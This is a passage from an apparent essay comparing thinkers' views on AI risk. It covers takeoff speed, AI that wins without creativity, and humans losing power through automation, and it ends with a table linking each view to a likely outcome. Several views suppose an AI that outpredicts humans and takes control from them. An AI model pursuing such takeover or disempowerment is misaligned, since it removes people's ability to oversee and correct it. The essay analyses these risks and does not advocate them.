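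By one measure, AI progress has so far been closer to what Christiano describes. The organisation METR has found that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has grown roughly exponentially for several years. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this finding, but they compare exponential growth to bacteria that double every hour. The colony takes a day or two to become visible, and a few hours later it fills the dish. AI progress could be just as smooth and still leave little time to develop a brain implant.

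The researcher Tom Davidson also forecast change that would be gradual but fast. Open Philanthropy, which published his report, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Full automation requires both a capable enough AI and enough computers to run a copy for every worker. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he estimated about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

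### Winning without creativity

Deutsch looks for danger from artificial people, and his opponents mostly look for it from a superintelligence with its own goals. Both can overlook a system that never creates an explanation but still outperforms people in trade, persuasion or conflict.

Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, draw a distinction much like Deutsch's between Type II systems, which can consciously create and understand explanatory knowledge, and Type I systems, which cannot. They regarded humans as the only known Type II systems, but Type I systems had already caused plenty of harm. A fraudster used AI to imitate the voice of a company's chief executive and obtained about $243,000. In Gabon, people knew that AI could fake videos, so some wrongly believed that an official video of the president was a deepfake, which contributed to a failed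 coup.

This fraud shows that a machine can win someone's trust without understanding why people trust each other. But a person planned it and kept the money, so we can't conclude from this case that a machine would commit fraud by itself.

Trade is harder to judge. Deutsch told Patel that an uncreative program might make a lot of money by *arbitrage*, profiting from differences in price. But he thinks arbitrage captures only a little of the value in the economy, and that most of it comes from new knowledge, such as the idea that people would want a smartphone. The Nintendo example supports his view, because each person who trades on a piece of information moves the price and leaves less profit for the next.

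Most people earn their living by applying knowledge that others created. They drive lorries, keep accounts or translate contracts. Deutsch told Harris that creating knowledge takes effort but applying it is automatic, and he mentioned unmanned factories. If he is right, machines could eventually do nearly all the work that doesn't need a new idea. Humans would still be the only ones who could create explanations, but most of them might be unable to find paid work.

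Humans could then lose political power too, even if no AI sought it. The computer scientist David Duvenaud discusses this possibility in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*. Governments listen to their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that got its revenue from automated companies and its security from automated weapons would have less reason to listen.

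Creativity gives one side an advantage in a conflict if that side has time to use it. The smallpox virus has no creativity, yet it killed far more Aztecs than Spanish soldiers did. Humans eventually eradicated smallpox with a vaccine, but they invented the vaccine more than two centuries after the Aztecs needed it. An uncreative AI might likewise win a week-long war against humans, even if it would lose one that lasted thirty years.

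Deutsch's view allows for this danger. He thinks the greatest threats come from weapons in the hands of people he calls enemies of civilisation, and an uncreative AI could be such a weapon. Pinker told Walker that sophisticated systems take large organisations to build, which makes them harder for a lone criminal to misuse. But he admitted that nobody knows whether defenders will always outsmart people who might, for example, use AI to engineer a virus.

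It would also be risky to rely on today's systems being uncreative, now that they can prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations.

### Which views imply which outcome

| View | Likely outcome if it is right | What could change that outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsch: AGIs are people and can share our culture and hardware | Humans and AGIs make progress together, with the dangers humans already pose to each other | Brain add-ons arrive late, or people enslave AGIs |
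| Pinker, in Walker: AIs have only the goals that people give them | Humans keep AIs as tools | Malicious users, or goals that people specify badly |
| Bostrom: any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal | None by itself, since it only makes harmful goals possible | The goals that training actually produces |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: AIs will become better than humans at predicting and steering | Humans lose, whether progress is fast or slow | Nobody builds such an AI, its goals suit humans, or humans keep a large enough advantage |
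| Christiano: slightly weaker AIs will transform the world first | No sudden winner, and a few years of warning | An overlooked ability, or people who ignore the warning |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: power depends on access to tools and institutions | Humans stay in control while they control that access | People hand the access over to save time or money |
| An AI needs no creativity to win | Many humans lose income or influence even if AGI never arrives | Who owns the machines, and whether people have time to invent a response |
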